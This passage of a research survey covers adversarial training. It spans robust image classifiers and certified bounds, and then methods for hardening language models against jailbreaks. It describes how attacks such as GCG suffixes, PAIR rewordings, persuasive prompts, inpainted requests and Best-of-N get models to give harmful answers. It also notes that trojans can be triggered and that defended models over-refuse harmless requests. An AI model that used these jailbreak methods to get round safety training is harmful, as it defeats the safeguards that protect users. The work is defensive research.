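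RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists eleven CIFAR-10 entries whose developers ran an additional targeted attack as well as AutoAttack. The additional attack lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.13 points. This suggests that AutoAttack misses little that attacks of this type can find, although similar attacks may all miss the same weaknesses.

AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of defences with unusual components. One entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading classifier, which scores 73.71% without it. AutoAttack gave the modified version 75.28%, an apparent gain. When the attack used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original. Because of this problem, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally accept only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation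 loop in *RobustBench*, and they welcome attacks designed for a particular defence.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. They choose combinations of attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and compare them over the whole range of perturbation sizes. For limits on the change per pixel, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. However, their reference point is the best result from a large pool of attacks, so it still gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

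### Larger networks and more data

Most of the robustness reported for PGD training held up in the re-evaluations, but it was low to begin with. The original CIFAR-10 classifier gets only 44% of images right under attack. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to help. Their smallest networks couldn't learn to resist PGD and assigned every image to the same class, even though they reached good accuracy with ordinary training.

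The best score on RobustBench has since risen to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved it in 2024 with a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary classifier on the same list gets 94.78% of clean images right but none under attack. The best entry with the original architecture (WideResNet-34-10) and no additional images reaches 58.04%, so better training methods alone can produce about 14 of the 30 points gained.

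Progress on the leaderboard has stalled since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 classifier in first place, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in this category, none published after 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from their scaling laws that robustness would level off at about 90%, and that it would be impractical to get far beyond their own result through scale alone.

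Newer work on scale mostly doesn't measure robustness to near-optimal attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Their attacks included random perturbations, masks and changes of style, but none used the model's gradients to search for the worst case, so a model can improve on all of them and still fail under PGD.

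### Larger perturbations and other norms

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy against attacks at its training limit of 0.3, but lost its robustness abruptly just beyond that. Some decline is unavoidable, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey, and any network will then classify at most 11% of the test digits correctly, the share of the most common digit. But the drop didn't have to come so soon after 0.3.

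The choice of limit also affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking.

A norm is a way of measuring the size of a change. The limits so far apply to the largest change in any pixel value, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}$$

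On CIFAR-10, RobustBench limits $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 8/255 and $\ell_2$ attacks to 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, far above the $\ell_2$ limit. But an $\ell_2$ attacker can change a single value by 0.5, or about 128/255, which is sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Training on the changes allowed under one limit therefore leaves out many of those allowed under the other.

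*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points over ten RobustBench models when taking the worst case across several norms. That figure is approximate at best, because its model list gives one classifier 64.58% robust accuracy, while RobustBench gives 60.73%. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed to do much better, with good accuracy under $\ell_2$ changes of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. But they tested this only with PGD, and Square Attack later found failures on the same network that gradient attacks had missed, so the $\ell_2$ result is probably too high.

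Adversarial training can even make a model worse at handling changes it didn't train on. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, and the three $\ell_\infty$-robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the set of corruptions they took it from.

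### Bounding the worst case from above

Certified training replaces the attack's lower bound on the worst-case loss with an upper bound $U$:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{attack}},y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;U(\theta,x,y)$$

Weakening the attack no longer helps, and lowering $U$ far enough must also lower the worst case. If $U$ guarantees that the correct class always scores highest, the network is provably robust on that image to every attack within the limit.

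The simplest way to compute such a bound is to follow intervals through the network. Suppose each input $z_j$ to a layer lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. If $W^+$ holds the layer's positive weights and $W^-$ its negative ones, then

$$Wz+b\;\le\;W^+u+W^-l+b$$

and swapping $u$ and $l$ gives the lower limit. Repeating this for every layer takes little computation, but it ignores how the values depend on one another. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 2, their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic allows anything from −2 to 2. Errors of this kind build up over the layers.

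More elaborate bounds are tighter but can still be well above the true error, especially for networks trained without them. For the 400-unit PGD-trained network, whose exact error was 9.74%, the best earlier method could only guarantee an error below 15.41%. Training on the exact worst case would avoid the looseness of these bounds, but at 3.7 seconds per image, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 61 hours on eight processors, even for this tiny network.

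Certified training tightens the bounds by making the network simpler within the box. Tjeng and colleagues tested a certified and a PGD-trained MNIST network with the same design. At a limit of 0.1, the certified network averaged 121 undecided ReLUs per image, compared with 546 for the PGD-trained one. Its clean error was 1.89%, about twice the other's 0.96%. The certified network's exact robust error was 4.38%, while the PGD-trained network's is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%, so either network could be more robust.

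On MNIST, the loss of accuracy can be small even at a limit of 0.3. The most robust MNIST classifier that Croce and Hein tested, a certified one from 2020, had 98.38% clean accuracy. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack's estimate was 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so the estimate was at most 0.64 points too high. This is a useful check on AutoAttack, but its estimates may be less accurate for networks that weren't trained for provable bounds.

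Verifiable robustness lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, RobustBench has one entry marked as verifiably robust, also from 2020. It classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.14% for the original PGD-trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues. Its robust accuracy is between 32.24%, the proven lower bound, and 32.64%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained classifier could be less robust than this entry only if AutoAttack overstated its robust accuracy by more than 11 points. For the current leader, the overstatement would have to be more than 41 points.

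## Does training language models on internal perturbations protect them against attacks in text?

The image classifiers in the previous section trained on small changes to pixels, and most of the tests used changes of the same kind. For language models, the training and test attacks rarely match so closely. Attackers write text, but searching for text that works as an attack takes so much computation that developers mostly train on small perturbations of the numbers inside the model. Training against even a perfect attack on those numbers might not protect the model against attacks in text, because the perturbations it finds aren't text.

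### Training on suffixes and on embeddings

GCG needs so much computation because replacing a token is a large change to the input. The gradient is often wrong about which swaps will help, so the attack has to try hundreds of them at every step.

R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG suffixes despite the computation required. It reduces that computation somewhat by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them during training. Even so, *MIXAT* lists 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs) for a model with seven billion parameters, compared with about 13 GPU-hours for training on continuous attacks. Attackers later defeated R2D2 by adapting their attacks to it.

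For each harmful request $x$, the training data contain a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. In the continuous adversarial training (CAT) of Xhonneux and colleagues, the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of token embeddings, $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of them, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The model then trains on this loss:

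$$-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\;+\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third preserves ordinary answers $y_u$ to harmless requests $x_u$. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this loss for R2D2 and found the third term necessary because a model can otherwise do well on the loss by refusing everything. R2D2 and CAT therefore differ mainly in the changes they let the attack make. Xhonneux and colleagues also propose CAPO, which needs no harmless requests. It compares the model with its original version and pushes the preference for the refusal towards a fixed target, so the preference can't grow without limit.

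The perturbations are small. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, $\epsilon$ is 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of length $r$ that point in unrelated directions are about $\sqrt2\,r$ apart, which is nearly 19 times as far. Related words are closer together, but the allowed set will usually still contain no text except the original request. Even finding the worst perturbation in this set would therefore not guarantee that the model resists suffixes or rewordings. Training can protect against attacks in text only if the refusals the model learns generalise to inputs outside the set.

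### Perturbing later layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model up to some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb the activations between the two parts:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

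Casper and colleagues reason that later layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a perturbation there might set off a harmful behaviour even if nobody has found the text that triggers it. But some of the perturbed states can't arise from any real input. To keep the attack from straying too far, they clip the activations to the range found in the current batch.

Their attack is untargeted, since it only tries to make the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aim at a particular harmful answer instead:

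$$\min_{\delta_i}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\hat y_i\big)$$

They perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the request.

The results of Casper and colleagues were mixed. On ImageNet, latent training gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack than training on pixel changes did. Training on pixel changes left most of the networks more vulnerable to those attacks than before. On a text classifier, latent training was only about 1% better than training on embedding perturbations. They also trained a language model with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. In some settings, adversarial training without the trigger made the model more likely to respond to it.

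### Suffixes: the protection carries over

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that robustness to continuous attacks extends to attacks in text. They tested their models on 40 harmful requests with GCG and two attacks that produce readable prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR. Phi-3-mini, a small chat model, resisted all three attacks on every request after CAPO training, which took 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. But PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. The perturbations seem to matter, because training another model, Gemma, on the same data without them did not make it more robust.

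They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation produces with only four data points, all the models were versions of Gemma, and the correlation covers only suffix attacks.

Sheshadri and colleagues separated the effect of perturbations from that of ordinary refusal training. Against Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before any extra training, 3.9% after refusal training alone, and 0.9% when they added perturbations to the embeddings and later layers. Most of the drop came from refusal training. The perturbations mattered more against PAIR, which succeeded 8.9% of the time before extra training, 14.3% after refusal training alone, and 3.3% with perturbations. On Llama-2-7B, their method did at least as well as R2D2 on all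 but one measure and used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

More support comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained three classifiers built on language models to judge whether film reviews were positive. GCG succeeded against 2%, 10% and 14% of inputs after latent training, and against 58%, 35% and 19% after a version of R2D2. CAT at least matched R2D2 on all three. R2D2 might have improved with longer training, but for the computation spent, training on internal perturbations protected these classifiers against suffixes at least as well as training on suffixes did.

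### Rewordings: much of it does not

*MIXAT* tested the same methods on Zephyr-7B with a wider range of attacks. The persuasive rewordings (PAP) draw on 40 persuasion strategies. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. The human-written prompts are jailbreaks that people have circulated. The last column gives the share of harmless requests from a test called XSTest that the model still answers.

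| Training | Persuasive rewordings | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent, penalty for changed predictions | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
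| Latent, mixed with ordinary fine-tuning | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Persuasive rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MIXAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MIXAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stops suffixes but not persuasive rewordings, as the first section showed. Training on persuasive rewordings stopped nearly all of them and most of PAIR's rewordings, but let through 55% of the suffixes. CAT did reasonably well against suffixes but failed on more than half of the requests that PAIR rewrote.

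The "at least one attack" rate counts a request as broken if any of the tests succeeds on it, so it represents an attacker who tries them all. The tests include sending the plain request and two further attacks, TAP and AutoDAN. No single attack on R2D2 succeeded more than 65% of the time, but different attacks succeeded on different requests, and together they broke 77.5% of the requests. Adding attacks can raise the rate but never lower it, so comparing models on it is fair only when they have faced the same attacks.

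With only 40 requests, MIXAT's 15% is six requests, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 29%. Chance also affects the attacks. Three rounds of attacks on one released CAT model gave "at least one" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. The ten-point difference between R2D2 and CAT in the table could therefore be due to chance. MIXAT's lead is too large to explain this way, and it held up on 240 requests tested without GCG, where attacks succeeded on 6.7% of requests against MIXAT and 56.2% against CAT.

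R2D2's good result against PAIR didn't hold up on harmful requests from XSTest, where PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 90% against the undefended model. Xhonneux and colleagues had already noticed that R2D2 refused a plain command to tell a story but agreed to explain how to build a bomb when they asked politely. The model seems to have learned to refuse the imperative style of its training requests, so a low attack success rate on similarly worded requests is weak evidence that it resists rewordings in general.

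All the effective methods also made the models less helpful. On XSTest, MIXAT cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.8% to 74%, and three training runs ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. On Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 98% to 40%. MIXAT barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, but developers usually run those tests without chat formatting, so a model that refuses too much in conversation can still do well. The trade-off is clearest in latent training. The version in the table that stayed helpful had little robustness, and the more robust version refused most harmless requests.

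### Weak search or the wrong changes?

A failure under a test attack can mean that the training attack searched its allowed set badly, or that the set didn't include the changes that matter. *MIXAT* contains experiments that tell these apart. The method first rewords a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version, so its allowed set is

$$\{x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

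where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains the rewordings of $x$. By default it does this for about half of the training batches and perturbs the plain requests in the others.

Persuasive rewordings succeeded 47.5% of the time after purely continuous training, but only 12.5% of the time when one training batch in ten used rewordings instead. The "at least one" rate fell from 75% to 22.5%. The search over perturbations was the same in both cases. The model had failed on rewordings because the set of changes it was trained against didn't include them, so searching that set better would probably have helped little. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that training against a one-step attack gave about as much robustness as training against a ten-step attack, which again suggests that the search wasn't the main limit.

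In the reverse experiment, GCG succeeded 55% of the time against a model trained only on rewordings. Adding a perturbation to every reworded request during training cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the "at least one" rate from 77.5% to 12.5%. Perturbations apparently substitute fairly well for suffixes in training, even though they add no tokens.

Applying both changes to the same request works better than training on them separately. With rewordings in one batch out of ten, the "at least one" rate was 47.5% for the separate version and 22.5% for the combined one. Adding GCG suffixes to the mixture helped further but raised the training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16.

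A weak search for perturbations can also ruin the protection. To save computation, He and colleagues searched for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, with some of its neurons removed, and then trained the full model on them. The table shows how often GCG succeeded against the film-review classifier they trained this way. Against the undefended classifier, GCG succeeded 97% of the time.

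| Neurons removed from the copy | GCG success against the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, chosen for low importance | 33% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 95% |
| 50%, chosen for low importance | 89% |
| 75%, chosen for low importance | 95% |

The type and size of the allowed perturbations were the same throughout, so the losses of robustness came from worse training attacks. He and colleagues ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss. Removing the least important quarter saved about 20% of the computation for a small loss of robustness. Attacks computed in advance are also weaker. When MIXAT's training used attacks computed once on the original model, the "at least one" rate roughly doubled on both models tested, to 25% for Zephyr-7B and 52.5% for Llama-3-8B.

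Training therefore needs a reasonable search for attacks, but the search can't make up for types of changes that training leaves out. When CAT and R2D2 fail on rewordings, it is mainly because they train on the wrong set of changes.

### Concentrating on hard examples

WARDEN, the method of Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attack as it is and gives more weight to the requests on which it does best. Instead of averaging the losses $L_i$, it minimises

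$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

plus a term that helps to set $\tau$. In a weight update, each example then counts in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. Suppose a batch holds two requests with losses 1 and 3. At $\tau=2$ the harder one gets 73% of the weight, and at $\tau=0.5$ it gets 98%. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns back into ordinary averaging. The best version solves for $\tau$ again at each update.

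On Mistral-7B, this cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with almost no change in usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues tested plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but none of the rewording attacks that worked best against CAT. Reweighting can only make better use of the attacks that training already includes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different ones.

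### Requests missing from the training data

Rewordings can also count as new requests instead of changes to old ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, take this view. They distinguish the average worst-case loss over the training requests, $R_{\text{emp}}$, from the average over all the requests people might make, $R_{\text{pop}}$. With the gap $g$ from the earlier sections, this gives

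$$R_{\text{pop}}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i L(\theta,A(x_i,\theta),y_i)}_{\text{training loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i g(\theta,x_i)}_{\text{weak search}}\;+\;\underbrace{R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}}}_{\text{missing requests}}$$

A stronger training attack reduces only the second term. To reduce the third, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give it a harmful answer and have it write requests that would lead to that answer. They generate 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours, keep the 16 that work best on the undefended model, and apply continuous attacks to those. They call the method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

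The same generator is also one of the test attacks, called Inpainting. Best-of-N, another attack in the table, tries many random variations of a request. The results are for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
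| MIXAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated requests, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Without the Inpainting column, CAT would look about as robust as DAT. A test with the wrong attacks can therefore miss most of a model's failures, even when it includes GCG. MIXAT, which trains on rewordings, suffixes and perturbations together, still failed on 77% of the requests under Inpainting. DAT has an advantage on this attack because it trained on output from the same generator, though on different behaviours. On the other three attacks, DAT did no better than MIXAT overall.

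Training on generated requests without perturbations protected well against Inpainting, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time, so both parts of the method are necessary. More varied training requests also helped, with Inpainting's success falling from 54% to 22% as the number per behaviour rose from 1 to 16. Quality mattered too, since training on the 16 least effective requests left Inpainting's success at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

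In these runs, Hu and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the size of the embedding perturbations. In principle, this allows every text with the same number of tokens as the request. CAT still failed on Inpainting, presumably because a short search from one request finds nearby failures but never reaches differently worded ones. Allowing larger changes isn't enough, and the searches also have to start from different points.

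They also prove that if the generator's requests differ from real ones by at most $\eta$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event), and the loss never exceeds $M$, then training on the generator's requests estimates $R_{\text{pop}}$ with an error of at most $2M\eta$. This bound gives little practical assurance because nobody knows $\eta$ for real language, and keeping only the most effective requests changes the distribution to which the bound applies.

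### Inserted text

Some of the clearest evidence about missing changes comes from models that score text, because it's easy to tell when an attack on them has worked. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied search models and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They varied the strength of each training method and checked whether robustness improved as the strength increased.

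Stronger training on embedding perturbations or token swaps generally made it harder to raise a text's score by swapping tokens, but often did little against inserted text. "Stronger" here means a larger perturbation limit or more weight on the adversarial loss. For reward models, the correlation between the strength of embedding training and the success of inserted sentences was 0.07, so stronger training brought no improvement. Stronger training helped search models that retrieve passages (correlation −0.58), but helped models that reorder the retrieved passages much less (−0.17). The embedding attack always took one step, so these results don't show what a longer search would achieve.

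The table gives results at medium strength for the models that reorder passages. An inserted sentence succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises the passage's score. An inserted query succeeds if copying the user's search query into an irrelevant passage moves that passage to first place. Token swaps nearly always succeed eventually, so their column gives the average number of edits needed, counting failed attempts as 512.

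| Training | Token swaps: edits needed | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Embedding perturbations | 76 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of edits the swap attack needed but didn't help against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated failures from inserted sentences but made swap attacks slightly easier. The combined method, which also trains on simple misspellings and word changes, kept most of both benefits. The models' average score on their normal ranking task also rose, from 61.5 to 62.4.

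## How strong must the training attack be for language models?

Most of the failures in the previous section came from training on the wrong kind of change. Even with the right kind, developers must choose how strong to make the training attack. A stronger attack searches harder, can add more tokens or, where attackers can fine-tune the model, simulates more fine-tuning steps, and each of these makes training slower. In experiments that vary these settings, a moderately strong training attack often protects against a stronger attack of the same kind, while very weak attacks protect much less.

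### Random and searched synonyms

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) made an early comparison using synonym attacks. The attacker may replace up to a tenth of the words in a text with synonyms, and a robust classifier should still give the same answer. One dataset, IMDB, consists of film reviews averaging 242 words, each with about $10^{64}$ permitted versions. The strongest attack, best-first search, replaces one word at a time and returns to an earlier version when the current one stops looking promising. It could run the model up to 1,000 times per review during training and 2,000 times during testing.

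The table gives their results on IMDB. Training time is relative to ordinary training.

| Training examples | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 41.2% | 1× |
| Embedding perturbations | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| Eight random versions of each review | 60.9% | 8× |
| One best-first search against a finished model | 54.3% | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, chosen again at every step | 68.5% | 249× |
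| Best-first search at every step | 78.9% | 271× |

Training on random versions made the model more robust than training on the results of a single round of searching, and took less than a seventh of the time. The search found examples that fooled the first model, but the retrained model presumably had different weak points. Searching again at every step avoids this problem and gave the best result, but it made training 271 times slower.

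The last two methods took about the same time and had the same limit of 1,000 runs, so the 10-point difference between them comes mostly from how well the attack searches. A weak test attack doesn't reveal this difference. Both classifiers had 87.0% robust accuracy against random synonyms, but 68.5% and 79.0% against best-first search.

Searching for strong attacks matters less when each sentence has few permitted versions. SST-2, another of the paper's datasets, consists of short sentences from film reviews, with only about 28 permitted versions each. Adding one random version of every sentence to the training data gave 83.5% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% for best-first search at every training step.

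### Longer searches for suffixes

An attacker can search a very large set of suffixes. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers against ten-token GCG suffixes. They built the classifiers on two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). The tasks included recognising spam and picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

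In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean texts. They lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps at the start of training to 64 by the end, because a search of fixed length soon struggled to find any failures. With 128 candidates per step, a 64-step search tries 8,192 suffixes, about a thirtieth of the 256,000 in GCG's original setting.

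On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The protection held at every model size when the test search ran for 128 steps, twice as long as the longest training search. But 128 steps try only about 6% as many suffixes as the original GCG setting, and the success rate kept rising smoothly as the attack ran longer. These results support training on a search half as long as the test search, but they don't show how the models would do against full-length GCG.

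### Other attacks and other positions

The same models also resisted BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, keeps the seven best candidates at each stage, and needs no gradients. BEAST added 25 tokens, more than the training attack, but Howe and colleagues used settings that made it faster and weaker than the original version. Models that resisted GCG better also resisted BEAST better, and larger models had no special advantage.

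Training on a weaker attack, which tried between 1,024 and 2,048 random suffixes per text, protected models much less well against GCG. For small models, it lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models detect attacks by simple cues and so benefit from seeing many strange suffixes, while larger models need more sophisticated examples. If they are right, very weak training attacks will become less useful as models grow.

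Howe and colleagues also moved the ten tokens to other places in the text. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through, the large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also matters. The smallest Qwen2.5 model stayed robust to this change on spam but not on the harder task of comparing conversations.

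No model size reliably resisted GCG when the attack put its tokens at the beginning of the text. This is based on only one run per model, because changing the beginning forces the model to process the whole text again, which makes the attack much slower. The attack differed from the training attack only in where it put the tokens, so a longer search during training would probably not have helped.

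### Doubling the compute on both sides

Attackers and developers can both spend more computation, so Howe and colleagues compared how much each gains from it. They estimated the attack compute $A$ needed to reach a 2% success rate on a single input, after the developer had spent an amount $D$ on adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly along a line with slope $s$, which means that

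$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. Suppose it is 0.5. If the developer doubles the training compute, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5}\approx1.4$ times as much compute as before to reach the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute will succeed more often than before. To make the attack require ten times as much compute, the developer has to use a hundred times as much for training. The slope was even lower when the test attack differed from the training attack.

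Whether attacking takes less total computation than training the model depends on the height of the line as well as its slope, so a slope below 1 isn't enough to show that it does. It also depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to attack, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker has to spend computation on each input.

Howe and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about larger models, although size alone didn't reliably help. Before adversarial training, for example, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. But as adversarially trained models grew, attackers needed more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

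That is far from certain. The slope for any one model stays below 1, so the advantage has to come from larger models, and $D$ doesn't include the compute for pretraining them. The trend also comes only from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and one type of attack. A better attack would immediately lower $A$. A better training method could help the defender, and Howe and colleagues point out that latent adversarial training finds its training examples with less compute than GCG.

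### Longer suffixes

Attackers can also add more tokens. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the training suffixes can be much shorter than the ones attackers will use. What matters, according to their analysis, is the ratio

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attacker's suffix in tokens, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length used in training. A model trained at 20 tokens and tested at 120 has a ratio of $\sqrt{120}/20\approx0.55$. A model trained at 5 tokens reaches the same ratio at a test length of only 7.5, since $\sqrt{7.5}/5\approx0.55$. In general, the test length that gives this ratio is $0.3\,M_{\text{train}}^2$, so doubling the training length quadruples it. Training at 40 tokens, for example, would correspond to a test length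 of 480.

The theorem behind this ratio is about a much simpler model than a chatbot. It is a transformer with one linear layer that sees $N$ worked examples of a regression problem in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. Each example consists of $d$ numbers. The attacker adds $M$ extra examples at the end and can shift each of them by a limited distance. Fu and colleagues prove that, after adversarial training, the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

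$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2r^4$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. It stays constant if the training length grows in proportion to the square root of the test length, and rises quickly if the training length grows more slowly. With a test length of 120 tokens and a training length of 5, the ratio of the square root of the test length to the training length is 2.19. That is four times the ratio for training at 20 tokens, and it makes the last term 256 times as large.

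The theorem sets an upper limit on how fast the error can grow, but that limit may be high because the last term also contains $N^2$. An upper limit also doesn't prove that models trained on very short suffixes must fail. The proof doesn't automatically apply to real language models, which have many non-linear layers and face attackers who choose tokens.

Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea separately on five open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model against GCG at six suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it at eight lengths from 5 to 120. When the test attack was also GCG, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was above 0.7 for every model. Results were mixed for the four other suffix attacks, none of which showed a significant correlation on Llama-3-8B. For AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, the lack of correlation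 is mainly because training had reduced their success rates to nearly zero on most models.

The correlations are weaker evidence for the square root than they seem. Each is computed from 48 points, but the points are not independent because they come from only six trained versions of a model. The correlations would also be positive under many other rules in which success rises with the test length and falls with the training length, such as one based on $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$.

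Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment, and this result doesn't depend on the exact formula. The table shows how training on longer suffixes affected PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that add no suffix. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction.

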